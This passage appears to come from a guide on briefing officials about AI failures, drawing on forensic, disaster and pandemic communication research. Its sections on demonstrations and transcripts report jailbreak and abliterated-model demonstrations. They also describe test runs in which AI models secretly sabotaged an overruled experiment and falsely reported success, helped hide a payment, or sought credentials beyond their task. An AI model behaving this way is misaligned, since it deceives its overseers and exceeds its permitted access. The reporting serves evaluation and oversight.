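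A better slide could have read, "The foam was about 640 times larger than anything in our tests, so we can't tell you the wing is safe. We need pictures of it." Even that might not have been enough, because managers had already refused the engineers' request for pictures, and the board also blamed them for rushing to the conclusion that the flight was safe.

AI tests can fall far short of real conditions. If a company has tested an agent on tasks of up to an hour and a ministry wants to leave it running for a week, the real task is 168 times as long as the longest test, and the slide's title should include that comparison.

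### Showing uncertainty to someone in a hurry

Korporaal, Ruginski and Fabrikant (2020), in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, tested how showing uncertainty on a map affects people's decisions. They asked 34 volunteers to imagine they were helicopter pilots rescuing someone in the Swiss mountains. On each of 16 maps, the volunteers chose among six landing sites, considering slope, distance from cables and ski lifts, and closeness to the casualty. On half of the maps, black dots covered areas where the slope estimates were unreliable. Half of the volunteers had 25 seconds per map and the others had no time limit.

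The time limit cut the average time per map from 28.7 seconds to 16.9. It had no clear effect on accuracy, which was 88.0% with the limit and 90.6% without. The dots did not clearly affect accuracy either, but they changed which of the acceptable sites volunteers preferred. Volunteers chose a gentler slope farther from the casualty 30.6% of the time on plain maps and 61.7% on maps with dots. This shift was much the same with and without the limit. Volunteers with no limit spent about four seconds longer on the maps with dots but were no more accurate.

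The accuracy figures leave out decisions that the hurried volunteers failed to make in time. Counting those as wrong would reduce their score to about 80%. The volunteers reported no extra stress, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a frightened minister would perform. They were not required to be pilots, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

The dots covered only slopes, and people moved away from whatever was under them. A briefer could easily produce the same effect by accident. If a chart uses shading to show uncertainty about the harm from leaving a model on, but shows the harm from switching it off as a solid line, an official may lean towards switching it off. The briefer should show the uncertainty in both estimates.

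*Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tested hazard maps on 81 people living near a volcano in New Zealand. Maps that shaded the danger gradually from low to high could make the threat seem greater than maps with separate hazard areas did, and they led to more cautious decisions under pressure. Caution may be right near a volcano, but the cautious choice is harder to identify when a hospital depends on an AI model.

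Clear edges on a chart can also mislead. Forecasters often draw a cone around a hurricane's likely path. The cone covers only about two thirds of the possible paths, but Korporaal and colleagues cite research showing that some people feel safe just outside it. Officials could misread a shaded band on a chart of suspicious accounts in the same way, so the briefer should say how often the true number would fall outside the band.

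Colour may be the quickest way to show uncertainty. In an experiment on forest fires by Cheong et al. (2016), people under time pressure judged the danger more accurately when different colours marked the uncertainty than when text, outlines or transparency did.

### Why a live demonstration persuades

In July 2003, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at parts of a shuttle wing and blew open a 16-inch hole. The crowd of about 100 gasped and cried "Wow!", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Foam called ‘smoking gun’ in space shuttle disaster*. Investigators had suspected the foam for months, but the test let anyone see the damage without knowing anything about Crater.

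A live demonstration gives officials something concrete that they can follow without statistics. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box into the White House to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

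Officials can also choose the test questions themselves, which gives them less reason to suspect that the briefer rehearsed the answers. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico account reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, describes a demonstration on April 22, 2026, in which government-backed researchers let members of the US House of Representatives question AI models without safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds.

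A demonstration can also quickly correct a false belief. CivAI, a nonprofit, built an app that got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give what looked like instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI showed the app privately about two dozen times in Washington, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Senior congressional staff were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that CivAI has also presented to state lawmakers, police and NIST staff.

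These accounts record how officials reacted, but not whether they made better decisions afterwards.

### What one success leaves out

The investigators ran the foam test to find out whether foam could break the wing, and one hole proved that it could. One success with CivAI's app was likewise enough to disprove the claim that guardrails always work. An official in a crisis usually has to know more than whether a failure is possible.

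One successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often a failure occurs. Suppose a briefer tries a jailbreak once in front of a minister and it works. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is also *p*. By the same 5% convention as the rule of three, the demonstration rules out only success rates below 5%, so the jailbreak might work anywhere from one time in 20 to every time. A recording chosen from an unknown number of attempts rules out only a rate of zero.

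A live demonstration that fails can mislead just as badly. A jailbreak that works 60% of the time will fail in about two out of five demonstrations, and a minister who sees it fail may conclude that there is no problem.

A demonstration of one model also doesn't test what other tools would do. Casagrande's test tubes were alarming, but no one could tell from them whether a textbook would have given him the same recipe. He was also a trained biochemist, so they were poor evidence of what a novice could achieve.

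The official may not be able to judge the output either. TIME's reporter had no way to check whether CivAI's instructions would work. CivAI said independent experts had found them "by and large correct", but in Anthropic's own trials Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below the company's threshold for danger. Google said it could not verify the research. Both models were also older, and the companies had since given newer ones stronger safeguards, so the demonstration was weak evidence about the newest models.

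Officials may misunderstand which failure they are seeing. The headline about the House session called the models "jailbroken", but the researchers had used "abliterated" models, in which somebody has disabled the mechanism that makes a model refuse. A jailbreak leaves that mechanism in place. The remedies differ because a developer can add a classifier to its own service but not to an altered copy that someone else is running. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so the lawmakers could not ask the developers about them.

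### A fair demonstration

The House session included one useful control. The researchers asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration, and the ordinary model refused. The comparison showed the effect of the safeguards, but not whether the altered model's plan was better than what an attacker could find without AI. The published accounts of the three AI briefings mention no comparison with an ordinary, non-AI tool.

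A briefer can prepare a fairer demonstration in five steps:

1. Write down the claim to test, such as "this jailbreak lets people use the model to break into systems like the health helpline's".
2. Choose a harmless task with a result the official can see. A copy of the helpline's booking system with a deliberately planted flaw is suitable, because it will be obvious whether the model got in.
3. Decide on the number of attempts in advance, and count all of them.
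4. Run the same task on an older model and with an ordinary tool, such as a free security scanner, allowing each the same time. Anthropic ran a similar comparison across models for Fable 5.
5. Show one success and one failure, and give the counts before either.

A demonstration should run the affected model with the same safeguards that its real users encounter. If the briefer has turned any off, they need to tell the official before the demonstration starts.

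The counts should come first. Spohn and colleagues' study of local officials suggests that a striking result can make the testing behind it look better than it was. This order is only a sensible precaution, because nobody has tested it on ministers watching an AI model.

With invented results, the briefer could say:

> We tried this 20 times today on a copy of the booking system, and the model got in 12 times. Last year's model got in twice in 20 tries. A free scanner found the flaw but couldn't use it to get in. I'll show you one attempt that worked and one that didn't. The real system has protection that the copy lacks, so we don't yet know whether the attack would work there.

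If there is no time for the comparisons, the briefer can still show the attempts and say that nobody has tried the task with other tools. A recording is usually safer than a live attempt because it can't break down in front of the minister, but the briefer needs to say how many attempts there were and how they chose the one shown.

### When a transcript extract is better

A transcript is the record of what a model read, wrote and did. A short extract works better than a demonstration when the official needs to understand how a model behaved, especially when it hid something. An extract is also more practical when the event took a long time. The test runs behind Anthropic's break-ins each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, too long to repeat in a meeting.

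*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an invented research project. After the project's leader overruled its objection to an experiment, the model secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully". It admitted what it had done only after the leader asked direct questions. A few lines from the transcript make the deception clear in a way that a success rate would not.

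But the choice of lines can change what an official concludes. In another of their tests, a founder was hiding from investors a payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the investors his misleading figure and later removed the payment from a file. In another run, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the notice and later warned the investors not to rely on it. An official who saw only one of these runs could think that GPT-5.5 helps with the deception, refuses to help, or exposes it.

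Lynch and colleagues guard against this by following their clearest transcript with others from similar runs and with counts, and by publishing every transcript. Even so, they chose a Gemini transcript in which the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. It did mention this in 12 of its 20 runs, so an official who read only the extract would miss a possible reason for its behaviour. A fair caption for the extract would be:

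> In a simulated workplace, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment and reported that it had succeeded. This is the clearest example the researchers found. The model interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight. In 12 of the 20 runs, though not in this one, it wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers were searching for failures, so these figures don't measure how often this would happen in real use.

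An extract from a transcript should include what came just before and after the striking line, and the briefer should mark any cuts. It should show what the model did as well as what it wrote about its reasons. For example, an official who read only the lines in which Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation might conclude that its attack through PyPI was an innocent mistake. But the model also tried to use credentials for online payment services, and it searched for cryptocurrency to buy the phone number required for an email account. Anthropic later published the whole transcript so that others could check its analysis.

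## Expert testimony and independent checks

A minister can't check Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 against the full transcript the way a specialist can. If two briefers disagree about what a transcript means, he has to decide which one to believe, and he may judge the people instead of the evidence. Officials did this in June, when they paid more attention to Katie Moussouris's politics than to her reading of Amazon's report.

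Courts have the same difficulty. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the role of the expert witness a paradox, because judges and jurors need help with subjects they don't understand, yet must also decide whether the help is any good. They have days or weeks of trial in which to decide, while a minister has much less time but can ask whatever he likes.

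### How jurors judge experts

Jurors who can't follow an expert's reasoning may rely on appearance, tone of voice, degrees or visual aids, according to Eldridge (2019), *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*. Another review, *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, adds two other cues, how much the expert earns from testifying and how often they do it. Some of these cues are reasonable, since a witness who always appears for the same side may well be biased.

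For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003), Ivkovic and Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that the jurors weighed both the expert and the content of the testimony. What the jurors remembered considering may differ from what persuaded them.

Experiments can separate the influence of an expert's explanation from the influence of who the expert is. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three studies with 1,853 mock jurors, who read an expert's testimony about traces of DNA left by touch. The researchers varied the expert's degree (doctorate or bachelor's), role (handling the evidence or only supervising) and gender. None of these had a consistent effect on verdicts. Only how satisfying jurors found the explanation consistently predicted how expert the witness seemed and, through that, the verdict.

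This is good news for a junior engineer who explains things well. It's less reassuring for the official, because jurors can find an explanation satisfying whether or not specialists would call it correct. (Two of the three studies also only measured satisfaction, so some jurors may have liked the explanation because they already believed the expert.)

An official can ask about things a fluent speaker might leave out. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, a study of reports and testimony in an Australian case, found that the experts tended to omit or say little about their own ability and the consistency of their opinions. When an expert explains an AI failure, the official can ask, "How often have you been right about this kind of problem?" and "Who else has looked at this, and do they agree?"

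### What experts say and what listeners hear

Forensic examiners often regard "match" as a weak word, meaning only that two samples look alike. In experiments that Eldridge reviews, people gave it about as much weight as a 1 in 10 million chance of coincidence. They gave less weight to "identification", which examiners use for their strongest conclusion. Officials could similarly misread "bypass", which testers may use for anything from one odd answer to full control of the model.

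Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks studied how such wording affects jurors and judges. The psychologist Wachtel (2017), summarising their 2009 paper, reports that the word "match" raised jurors' estimates of guilt much more than judges'. Jurors' opinions changed little when the expert explained the test's limits. Their earlier article, *Communicating Opinion Evidence in the Forensic Identification Sciences* (2008), reviewed evidence that opposing experts and cross-examination only partly counter an expert's influence. A briefer who overstates a finding therefore can't count on a later caveat or a rival to correct it.

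People can judge the same statistical evidence differently depending on how it is worded. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, asked 144 students to judge a suspect in a liquor store robbery whose hair was indistinguishable from one found in the robber's ski mask. Half of the students read that there was only a 2% chance of this if he was innocent. The others read that 2% of people had such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. The first group put the chance of guilt at 72% on average, and the second put it at 53%.

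Sixteen of the 72 students in the first group answered exactly 98%, compared with three in the second. They had apparently subtracted 2% from 100%, a mistake that Thompson and Schumann named the prosecutor's fallacy. This calculation leaves out how likely the suspect was to be guilty before anyone compared the hair.

A minister could make the same mistake if a briefer told him, "There's only a 2% chance we'd see this pattern in the logs if nobody was using the jailbreak," and he took this to mean there was a 98% chance that somebody was. If jailbreak use seemed only 1% likely beforehand, and would certainly produce the pattern, the chance is now about 34%.

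People can also dismiss such evidence too easily. In the second experiment, 73 students read about a murder suspect whom a detective thought 10% likely to be guilty. The suspect then turned out to share the killer's blood type, found in 1 person in 100, which should have raised the figure to about 92%. The students read two faulty arguments, one that the match made him 99% likely to be guilty and the other that it meant very little because about 2,000 people in the city had that blood type. Fifty students accepted the second argument, and only 16 saw that both were wrong. On average, the students thought the detective should raise his estimate to just 28%.

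Log entries like these may justify a much higher estimate of the chance of an attack than an hour ago, even if a developer sincerely argues that they prove nothing because thousands of ordinary programmers leave similar ones.

Researchers have not found a wording that avoids these problems. Many forensic scientists favour the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers and concluded that they don't answer that question. Explaining the ratio may not help much either. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025), slightly more people used the ratio correctly when they watched an expert explain it on video, but the prosecutor's fallacy was no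 less common.

Forensic scientists are supposed to report the strength of their evidence and leave the conclusion to the court. A briefer may also estimate how likely a conclusion is, for example by saying, "We think there's about a one in three chance that somebody is using this."

### What courts heard about Horizon

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows the risk of courts relying on a system's owner and builder for evidence that it is reliable. From about 2000, Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, software made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and it prosecuted many of them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

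Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution about how Horizon worked. Misra's expert could suggest possible faults but lacked the internal error records that might have confirmed them. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

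Around the time of the trial, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office, including Jenkins, were discussing a bug that had put false figures in the accounts of dozens of branches. The notes of their meeting included a warning that the bug could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's data. Misra's jury did not hear about the bug.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had not disclosed bugs he knew about and that prosecutors should not use him as a witness again. The Court of Appeal did not quash Misra's conviction until 2021. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness, which include telling the court about facts that hurt the side calling him.

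A group of 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, "was not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had many bugs, and he considered only the version introduced in 2017 far more robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

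The word "robust" caused problems even among specialists. Before the trial, the experts for both sides agreed that Horizon was relatively robust compared with other computer systems, but added that this did not mean infallible. A system that handles millions of transactions correctly can fit that description and still make an error that ruins someone at one branch. The courts needed to know whether Horizon could have produced a particular shortfall, and they couldn't determine that from its average performance.

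Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It mainly covers the harm to victims and their compensation. He concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office maintained "the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. He found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

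### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made Horizon harder to challenge. Under a 1984 act, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this impractical and recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament agreed, and the requirement ended in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches.

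Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This presumption is sensible for a clock or traffic lights, but in Horizon cases it meant that a defendant had to produce evidence of a fault when the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the records.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It wanted to focus on complex software and leave out routine evidence such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The consultation did not change the law, and replacing the presumption would probably take an act of Parliament.

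A minister isn't bound by any such presumption, but he can easily adopt one by accident. "We've found no evidence of misuse" sounds like an assurance that there was none, so he should ask who has the logs and whether anyone outside the company has seen them.

### When experts disagree

The Horizon trial is also an example of handling experts well. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, and the Post Office's, Robert Worden, had to write joint statements setting out where they agreed and disagreed. They disagreed about a great deal, but both accepted that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts. Even the lower number contradicted what sub-postmasters had heard for years.

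Some courts go further and question the experts together, which lawyers call concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The judge puts the same question to each expert, who can then challenge the other's answer. The practice became common in Australia before spreading to England. A 2005 evaluation by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal and a 2016 study for England's Civil Justice Council both reported that most of the people who had decided cases this way thought it improved the evidence. Neither study established that it led to more correct decisions.

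A minister could do something similar in a ten-minute call with the developer and an evaluator. The better talker may have an advantage, given what Gittings and colleagues found, so it would help if each gave a one-sentence written answer before the discussion starts.

He could also ask each expert to state the other's best point. The evidence for this is indirect. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, students with strong views on the death penalty judged new research less one-sidedly when told to consider whether they would have accepted it if it had pointed the other way. Telling them only to be fair made little difference. On June 12, this would have required Amodei to acknowledge that somebody had got past the safeguards within three days, and the officials to acknowledge that other public models could find the same flaws.

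More testing won't settle disagreements about values. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, saying it would stop attackers more reliably. Critics said it would cause terrible injuries, and ballistics experts argued for both sides. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked officials and residents how much weight to give stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and asked the experts to rate 80 bullets on each. By combining the answers, they found a bullet that stopped people better than the existing one without injuring them more, and the city council accepted it. This is only one case, and it was slow, but experts and officials can divide the work this way quickly. An evaluator can say what a jailbreak lets users do, and the minister can decide how much of that risk is worth taking to keep a helpline open.

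Experts may still disagree after the facts are sorted out. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for weeks of structured discussion. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A minister with an hour probably won't get the experts to agree, so he should aim to learn exactly what they disagree about.

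### Who can check a developer

An AI developer is in much the same position as Fujitsu. Its staff know the system best, they hold the records, and their employer loses money if an official switches the model off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that developers may avoid documenting risks because the documents could be used against them in lawsuits.

A developer's account can still be useful. Anthropic's September review of its own test incidents was harsher than its July one, and the company admitted in it that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. But an official can't tell in advance when a company will be that candid.

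Everyone else who might check the account has interests too. Amazon invested in Anthropic and supplied it, so it stood to lose if Anthropic was damaged, but it also sells its own AI models. The NSA, which confirmed Amazon's finding in June, had reportedly already wanted export controls. Moussouris was independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic had chosen her.

| Route | Speed so far | Access | Remaining conflicts |
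|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators (CAISI, AISI) | AISI found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours | Often the model before release, by agreement with the developer | CAISI belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5. AISI relies on developers' cooperation |
| Outside groups (METR) | An initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information | The developer grants the access and must agree to any extension |
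| A competitor | Amazon found its bypass within three days of release | Usually only what any customer can use | It may gain if the model is withdrawn, or fear the same treatment for its own |

In the first few hours, a government evaluator is usually the best choice if it already has access to the model and knows how to use it. A competitor can reproduce a jailbreak just as fast, but it can't tell whether anyone else has used the technique because it can't see the developer's logs. Similarly, Misra's expert could suggest what might have gone wrong but couldn't find out whether it had.

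METR's kind of access suits questions that take longer to answer, such as why a model ignored signs that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Because this promise comes from the company under investigation, an official relying on the result could ask for it to be a condition of the agreement.

Independent researchers have less access, and the confidentiality terms of most reporting programmes limit what they can say. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, those terms apply even after a jailbreak has been fixed. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Public warnings may therefore be absent only because the people who know about a problem can't disclose it.

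Two checks by parties with opposing interests are worth more than one only if each party ran its own tests. An official who hears that "two organisations have confirmed this" should ask whether the second just repeated the first one's steps, as the NSA may have done with Amazon's in June.

The briefer can make all of this easier by stating their own interest before the official has to ask. In an invented case, a developer's engineer might say:

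> I work for the company that built this model, and we will lose money if you switch it off. We think the jailbreak gives attackers very little. The AI Security Institute reproduced it this afternoon using its own prompts, so we agree that it works. The institute thinks we are underestimating it, because nobody has tried it on well-defended systems yet. We have found no sign of misuse in our logs, but only we have seen them. We can give the institute access tonight if you want someone else to check.

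## Setting out the options and their costs

An official who accepts that a jailbreak works still has to choose what to do about it, so the briefer has to explain the options as well as what the model did. For each option, the official needs to know what it would stop, what it would leave running, whom it would burden, how soon it would take effect and how easily he could reverse it.

Engineers can estimate how much harm each option would prevent, but the official has to weigh that against drawbacks such as missed calls to a health helpline, and defend the decision in public. Flood forecasters, seismologists and epidemiologists have all had trouble keeping these roles separate.

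### A forecast that people read as a ceiling

In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, and did about $3.6 billion of damage in and around them, according to the National Weather Service (1998). The service had published two predicted heights for the flood, which assumed different amounts of further rain and snow. The higher was 49 feet. According to the service's own assessment, the river had about an even chance of rising above that, but many people took the two figures as the lowest and highest possible.

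In interviews quoted in the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, the policy researcher Roger Pielke found that some people had read 49 as a maximum, some as an exact value and others as the middle of a range.

The previous record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet, so 49 feet may have sounded like a flood the towns had already survived. They raised their dikes to withstand up to 52 feet, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A three-foot margin looks generous if 49 feet is the maximum. Local officials needed to know the chance that the river would rise above 52 feet, and nobody could work that out from the single figure.

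In the National Weather Service log, the forecast stayed at 49 feet until April 13 and rose to 50 the next day. The dikes failed on April 18. The river reached about 54 feet and drove most of the towns' 60,000 people from their homes, and someone spray-painted "49 feet my A--" on a ruined house, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

A better forecast might not have saved the towns. *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a review of the whole warning system, found problems at every stage, from collecting data to acting on the forecast. In March, the service's director had told a national press conference to expect the "highest floods in 150 years", but the towns built their flood defences to the forecast height. After the flood, the service's reviewers recommended publishing the chance that a river would exceed a given height.

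Briefers make the same mistake with repair times. "The patch will be ready in two days" is often an engineer's middle estimate, but a minister will plan as if it were the latest possible date. A clearer statement would be, "There's an even chance we'll have it within two days, and we'd be surprised if it took more than five."

### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in January 2009. A local laboratory technician issued unofficial predictions of a larger one, and some residents left their towns. On March 31 the national Civil Protection Department brought its expert commission to L'Aquila for a public meeting. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a wiretap in which the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting in advance as "more of a media operation", meant to reassure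 people.

The commission concluded that a series of small tremors was not a "sure predictor" of a strong one, which Jordan considers correct but incomplete. Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told reporters that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, was wrong. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. A few hours before it, a strong tremor had shaken the city, and Vincenzo Vittorini had persuaded his frightened family to stay indoors because he remembered such reassurances. His wife and daughter died when their building collapsed.

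Jordan, who chaired an international commission on earthquake forecasting after the disaster, thinks the amateur predictions trapped the authorities into answering the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake would come. "Probably not" was accurate, because even in a dangerous area the chance is usually below 1% a day. But the tremors had raised that chance greatly, perhaps as much as 100-fold.

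Whether such a small chance matters depends on what people can do about it. It would hardly justify emptying a city for months, but it might well justify a night outdoors, which was the local custom after a strong tremor and was little trouble for a family. The experts could have given the chance, explained how much it had risen and described some easy precautions, then left the choice to others. The question "Is it safe to leave the model on?" is similarly misleading, and an AI briefer can respond by asking what the alternatives are.

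Prosecutors charged four scientists, two engineers and a government official with manslaughter over about a tenth of the deaths, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*. The prosecution accused them of a "generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk, though many scientists abroad thought they were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. A court convicted all seven in October 2012 and sentenced them to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and cut the sentence of the official, De Bernardinis, to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

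Jordan opposed the prosecution. His commission recommended that scientists give probabilities and leave decision makers to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed disasters. That advice is sound, but it would not have been enough here, because Bertolaso had chosen the message before the experts met. A briefer should ask what a meeting is for before agreeing to attend. If an official turns "unlikely" into "no danger", the briefer should correct the statement just as publicly.

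### Consensus and worst cases in the Covid-19 response

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers got most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report as chair of the public inquiry, Hallett (2025) considered the advice high-quality but found that ministers often struggled to understand it. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, wrote in his diary that Prime Minister Boris Johnson "just couldn't get" the idea of doubling times.

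SAGE gave its written advice as minutes that set out one agreed view. Reaching agreement took at most two extra days, but the minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in SAGE's modelling group, told the inquiry that a single view gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He thought a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask his top advisers which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view.

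Hallett concluded that consensus had worked well on balance, but she wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and explain any uncertainty. She also wanted advisers to offer ministers a "menu of options". This answers much of Woolhouse's objection without causing Van-Tam's problem, because experts can agree on the facts and still describe several ways a minister could respond. The UK Government (2026) has since agreed that decision makers need a range of options.

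Ministers also mistook scenarios for forecasts. A forecast estimates what will happen, whereas a scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions. A "reasonable worst-case scenario" is the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. In autumn 2020 the government publicly used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for their "predictions".

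In early 2020, a worst case had too little effect. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on the report's publication, Hallett said all four UK governments knew the virus might infect up to 80% of the population, yet she called February 2020 "a lost month". A worst case that comes without a probability or a list of possible actions is equally easy to dismiss or exaggerate. A briefer who describes what a jailbroken model could do to a hospital should explain in the same sentence what would have to go wrong first.

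The Treasury also produced no estimate of how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with a lockdown or without one. Its chief economic adviser told the inquiry that there were too many unknowns to make one. In September 2020 a paper for the chancellor called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing the economic effects of not imposing it. A few weeks later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

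Advisers and ministers did not keep to their own roles. John Edmunds, another modeller, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in early March 2020 because it wasn't clear that they were politically acceptable. Ministers soon needed that work. Ministers claimed to be "following the science" at half of their lockdown briefings in the first month, which Hallett thought obscured their own responsibility. A briefer on an AI failure should list withdrawal as an option even if the minister seems sure to reject it, and the minister should not say afterwards that the engineers made the decision.

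### Do people decide better with probabilities?

Forecasters have often left probabilities out of public forecasts for fear that people would misunderstand them. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested this concern in three experiments, reported in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and chose whether to pay to salt the roads overnight or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw how uncertain the forecast was, and some got advice on whether to salt.

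People who saw the uncertainty made better decisions. They salted more often when it was worth the money and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature became reluctant to act, but this reluctance was weaker among people who saw the uncertainty.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a similar task in which a decision aid recommended salting roads and was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Here too, adding a probability improved people's decisions, and it made them more willing to follow the aid's advice. A briefer therefore has reason to give both a recommendation and the probability behind it.

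These experiments are good evidence that people without training can use a probability when they face a clear choice with known costs. They are weaker evidence about a minister in a crisis, because the participants made the same kind of decision repeatedly and saw how each one turned out, while a minister may face a jailbreak once. Weather forecasters can also check their probabilities against thousands of past nights. A briefer who puts the chance that a new jailbreak is serious at 10% has no comparable record, so it helps to know how far off the estimate could be before the decision would change.

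### Four options for a failing model

In the example of the health service's helpline, suppose the testers don't yet know whether the jailbreak is serious, that is, whether attackers could use it to break into systems like the helpline's. The minister has four options, which broadly follow the range of measures CNAS proposed. The figures below are invented, cover one week, and use a single unit for money, disruption and harm.

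| Option | Certain cost | Harm if the flaw is serious | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it running with monitoring | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| Patch it in place | 3 | 140 | 17 |
| Restrict it to vetted users | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Withdraw it | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The expected cost of each option is its certain cost plus 10% of the harm. The certain cost of patching comes from false positives, and most of the harm under patching occurs in the two days before the patch is ready. Restricting the model cuts off the public but keeps the helpline open, because the health service is a vetted user.

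Withdrawing the model brings a certain loss of 20 but avoids harm of 400 if the flaw is serious, so it is better than leaving the model on when the chance of a serious flaw is above 20/400, or 5%. If the experts' estimates run from 8% to 25%, they don't need to agree on a figure, because withdrawal is better than leaving the model on at every estimate. If the estimates run from 2% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the briefer should tell the minister about the disagreement.

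Including the middle options changes the best choice at 10%, where patching and restricting both cost less than withdrawal. With these figures, monitoring has the lowest cost below about 1%, patching from there to 7.5%, restricting from 7.5% to 40%, and withdrawal only above 40%. A minister who had heard only of "on" and "off" would have withdrawn the model at 10%, at a cost 6 units higher than necessary. Officials could realistically overlook the middle options in this way, since the calls of June 12, 2026 were largely about withdrawing Fable 5.

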